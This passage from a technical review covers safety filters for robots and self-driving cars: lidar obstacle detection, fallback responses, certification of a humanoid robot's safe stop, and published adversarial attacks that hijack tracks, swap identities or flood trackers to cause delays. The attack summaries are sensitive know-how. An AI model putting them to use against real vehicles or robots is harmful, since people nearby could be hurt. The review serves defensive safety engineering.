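- The obstacle is wide enough for the beams to hit it. With the lidar used in Waymo's public dataset, this means 17 cm at a distance of 75 m.
- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle, so the car needs other sensors for the area right beside it.
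- Data arrives on time, and nobody sends the lidar false signals.

The mathematical analysis covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove noise and draw a boundary around each obstacle.

#### How Bansal and colleagues tested it

The test plan had 2,400 simulated runs towards a stationary vehicle, with starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and starting distances from 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, the learned detector was made to miss the vehicle. At starting speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment. A car could still crash, since one that starts at 15 m/s only 10 m from an obstacle can't stop in time.

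They also ran the simple detector on 16 recorded Waymo drives in clear weather. The drives contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a single vehicle that the detector had split in two. They found no real misses, but many of the labels mark the same vehicles in successive frames, so the sample contains fewer than 7,565 distinct obstacles.

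False alarms from the simple detector make the car brake unnecessarily. In one run past a vehicle in the next lane, they caused some extra braking but hardly changed the car's speed. A single run can't show how often this would happen in traffic.

A robot arm could use the same idea by searching the depth image for anything that rises above the table and has no track. This would catch a box that the object detector doesn't recognise, but probably not a clear glass. If the depth search and the object detector use the same camera, the arm can block the view of both at once.

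### Choosing a response

| Response | What it assumes | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the obstacle | the last position was right and the object moves no faster than assumed | a detour, or no way through |
| Slow down | at the lower speed, the sensors will find the obstacle in time | a longer task |
| Move the camera or the arm to regain the view | the robot can make this movement without hitting anything | several seconds, and perhaps a lost grasp |
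| Stop | the robot can stop before contact, and standing still is safe | interrupted work, often with a manual restart |

Weak evidence of a failing track is enough to justify a response that barely disrupts the arm's task. If a glass disappears behind the arm, the filter can enlarge the region the arm avoids from the first missed frame, which has almost no effect on the task if the glass reappears 100 ms later. If the glass stays hidden for a second, the arm can slow down and then move out of the camera's view. Moving back along the path it just took is usually safest, although someone may have reached in behind it. The arm should stop if the camera still can't detect the glass or if the enlarged region leaves no room to move.

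If a robot arm stopped for two seconds each time a track failed the innovation test, false alarms alone would keep it still about two-thirds of the time. Stopping only after three failures in a row would reduce this to less than 1%. The designer has to add the time spent waiting for the second and third failures to the delay used to calculate the separation distance.

If the robot has lost all means of finding the obstacle, slowing down only makes the collision later and gentler. A gentle collision may be acceptable when the obstacle is a glass on a table, but it may not be when the obstacle is a person next to a heavy machine.

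The designer also needs to plan a response for when the safety filter finds no permitted command, because Agarwal's software then sends the original command.

### When stopping is not safe

Industrial safety systems usually treat a machine without power as safe. Brakes hold a factory arm in place when it loses power, but a drone falls. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses hovering as the fallback for air taxis. Hovering is safe only while the motors, sensors and control software keep working.

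In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues studied a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid robot that carried small cubes in a 3 × 1.5 m cell. A light curtain guarded the cell's open side. If someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless command to the robot, whose own software then had to bring it to a balanced standstill.

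How quickly the robot can stop depends on where it is in its step. It can slow down fast with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to place that foot before it can stand still, and braking too sharply can topple it. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds.

They put the worst-case total, from the light curtain to standstill, at about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.8 m. This assumes a typical wireless delay of up to 39 ms. The system allows up to 192 ms before it treats the connection as lost, and a delay that long raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds, or 2.0 m of walking. Both distances are longer than the cell's shorter side, even before adding the robot's own movement.

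The researchers cut the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. No falls in 12 trials is compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22%. The researchers left a full measurement of stopping distances and false alarms to a later study.

#### What the study says about certification

Ding and colleagues, all at Siemens, argue that engineers can assess the light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller with existing methods, and that such components can reach performance level e, the highest in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. They do not claim that the complete robot meets a certified safety level.

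For comparison, the study cites a Siemens emergency stop that reaches this level with two monitored switches that cut the power. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is about seven per billion hours. The humanoid uses balancing software instead of those switches. No failure rate exists for that software, it runs on a computer without a safety rating, and no standard covers its response. The study identifies this software as the part engineers can't yet certify, but doesn't solve the problem.

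The robot also had a lidar that stopped it in front of nearby obstacles. Ding and colleagues left this function out of their safety argument because they had not established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the system. The same objection would apply to a tracker and safety filter on such a robot.

### Attacks designed to pass the checks

Attacks are the hardest test of these checks because an attacker can choose errors that look normal, while accidental errors often look unusual. In many published attacks, the attacker knows the model and can alter the digital image, so their success rates don't directly predict the risk to a robot in use.

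#### Moving or detaching a track

A tracker smooths out isolated detection errors, which makes simple attacks on the detector less effective. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can exploit this smoothing to make a track leave its object and not return. Their attack succeeded almost every time after altering three frames on average, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. They demonstrated it on altered video, not in the physical world.

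An attacker may not need to alter the image to fool a tracker. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) made trackers confuse two people through one person's movement alone. The table shows how often the identities changed when two people crossed in front of a stopped car. The simulation used exact detections and two people who looked the same. In the real tests, people in similar clothes made 40 attempts without computer guidance.

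| Tracker | Simulation: attack | Simulation: ordinary crossing | Real people: attack | Real people: ordinary crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% | 15% | 37.5% | 16% |
| ByteTrack | 45% | 16% | 37.5% | 16% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| StrongSORT | 77% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Real attackers were much less successful than simulated ones. StrongSORT, which compares appearance and adapts its Kalman filter's noise settings, resisted all 40 attempts in this test, but it failed in 15% of attempts when the people walked parallel to the car. Even without an attack, SORT and ByteTrack made errors in one crossing in six.

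An age limit would not catch this attack, because every image is recent and genuine. Matching people by appearance helps if they look different. When they wore different clothes, the attack's success rate against another tracker, BoT-SORT, fell from 37.5% to 17.5%. Wang and colleagues also suggest adding depth from lidar or several cameras, which can separate people who overlap in a single image. If a safety filter avoids both people, the main danger is a wrong velocity estimate.

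Jump limits have a similar weakness, since they can miss a false track that moves smoothly. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) examines networks in which several sensors agree on shared tracks. An attacker could take over another object's label with an abrupt, physically implausible path, which a jump limit could catch, but a smooth, plausible path also worked.

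Newer trackers that use learned memory are vulnerable too. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), simulated physical effects such as blur and noise cut the identity-matching score by 8 to 9 points even for the more robust trackers. The attack worked better in crowded scenes. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), a benchmark of image attacks on real-time trackers, describes how altered images break up real tracks and create false ones.

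One defence is to look for contradictions between sensors. *AD²* (2026) describes a learned monitor that compares overlapping camera views and successive images, since altered images are often inconsistent with one another. This approach doesn't suit attacks that rely only on movement, because all the cameras then show the same real event.

#### Slowing the tracker down

Other attacks delay the estimates by filling the tracker with false objects, so that matching detections to tracks takes much longer. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raised the processing time of a SORT-based system to 1,082 ms per frame, about 50 times the normal time. A car at 10 m/s travels almost 11 m in 1,082 ms.

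Ma and colleagues then added the measured delays to a driving simulator. The car crashed in 95% of 80 runs on average, compared with none without an attack. The attack altered digital images and required full knowledge of the detector, and they say it is unclear whether it would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) later reported an average delay of 2.5 seconds with a physical version, measured on videos filmed from a moving vehicle.

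*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested digital attacks on systems with detectors whose computing time doesn't depend on the number of objects. The attacks still slowed the tracker, which runs after the detector. When the attack changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a system with ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and missed no 33 ms deadlines. With changes of up to 32 levels, one system with a different tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

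Attackers can also cause delays through messages from other vehicles. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, lists an attack on cars that share sensor data. The attack increased the total delay more than 90-fold, to over three seconds per frame, and succeeded every time on a real vehicle testbed. The survey also warns that a large slowdown in one component doesn't always cause a large slowdown in the whole system.

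Limiting how many detections the tracker accepts is the obvious defence, but it can discard real obstacles. In the *TrackFlood* tests, a limit of ten almost removed the slowdown for one detector but also discarded 58% of that detector's normal detections.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, instead limit the work inside the tracker and delete suspicious tracks when an alarm persists. They tested this on a pedestrian video with an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin:

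| | No attack or defence | Attack without defence | Attack with TrackShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking time | 3.3 ms | 139.9 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Frames that took over 50 ms | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Average number of tracks | 20.5 | 1,678 | 1.8 |

The defence restores the speed but not the tracks. During a persistent alarm, it deletes every new track in the same frame it was created, so a person who walks into view gets no lasting track. The safety filter then receives data on time but with most of the obstacles missing, and a limit on data age would not detect the problem. The attack images were also prepared against the undefended system, so the results don't show how well the defence resists an attacker who adapts to it.

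On a robot, such an alarm should therefore also trigger a fallback. An age limit on the estimates triggers one even with an undefended tracker, because the robot slows down or stops when estimates arrive late. However, an attacker can then stop the robot at will. A forced stop is mostly a nuisance for an arm at a table, but it can cause an accident when the robot is a car on a motorway or a humanoid in mid-step.
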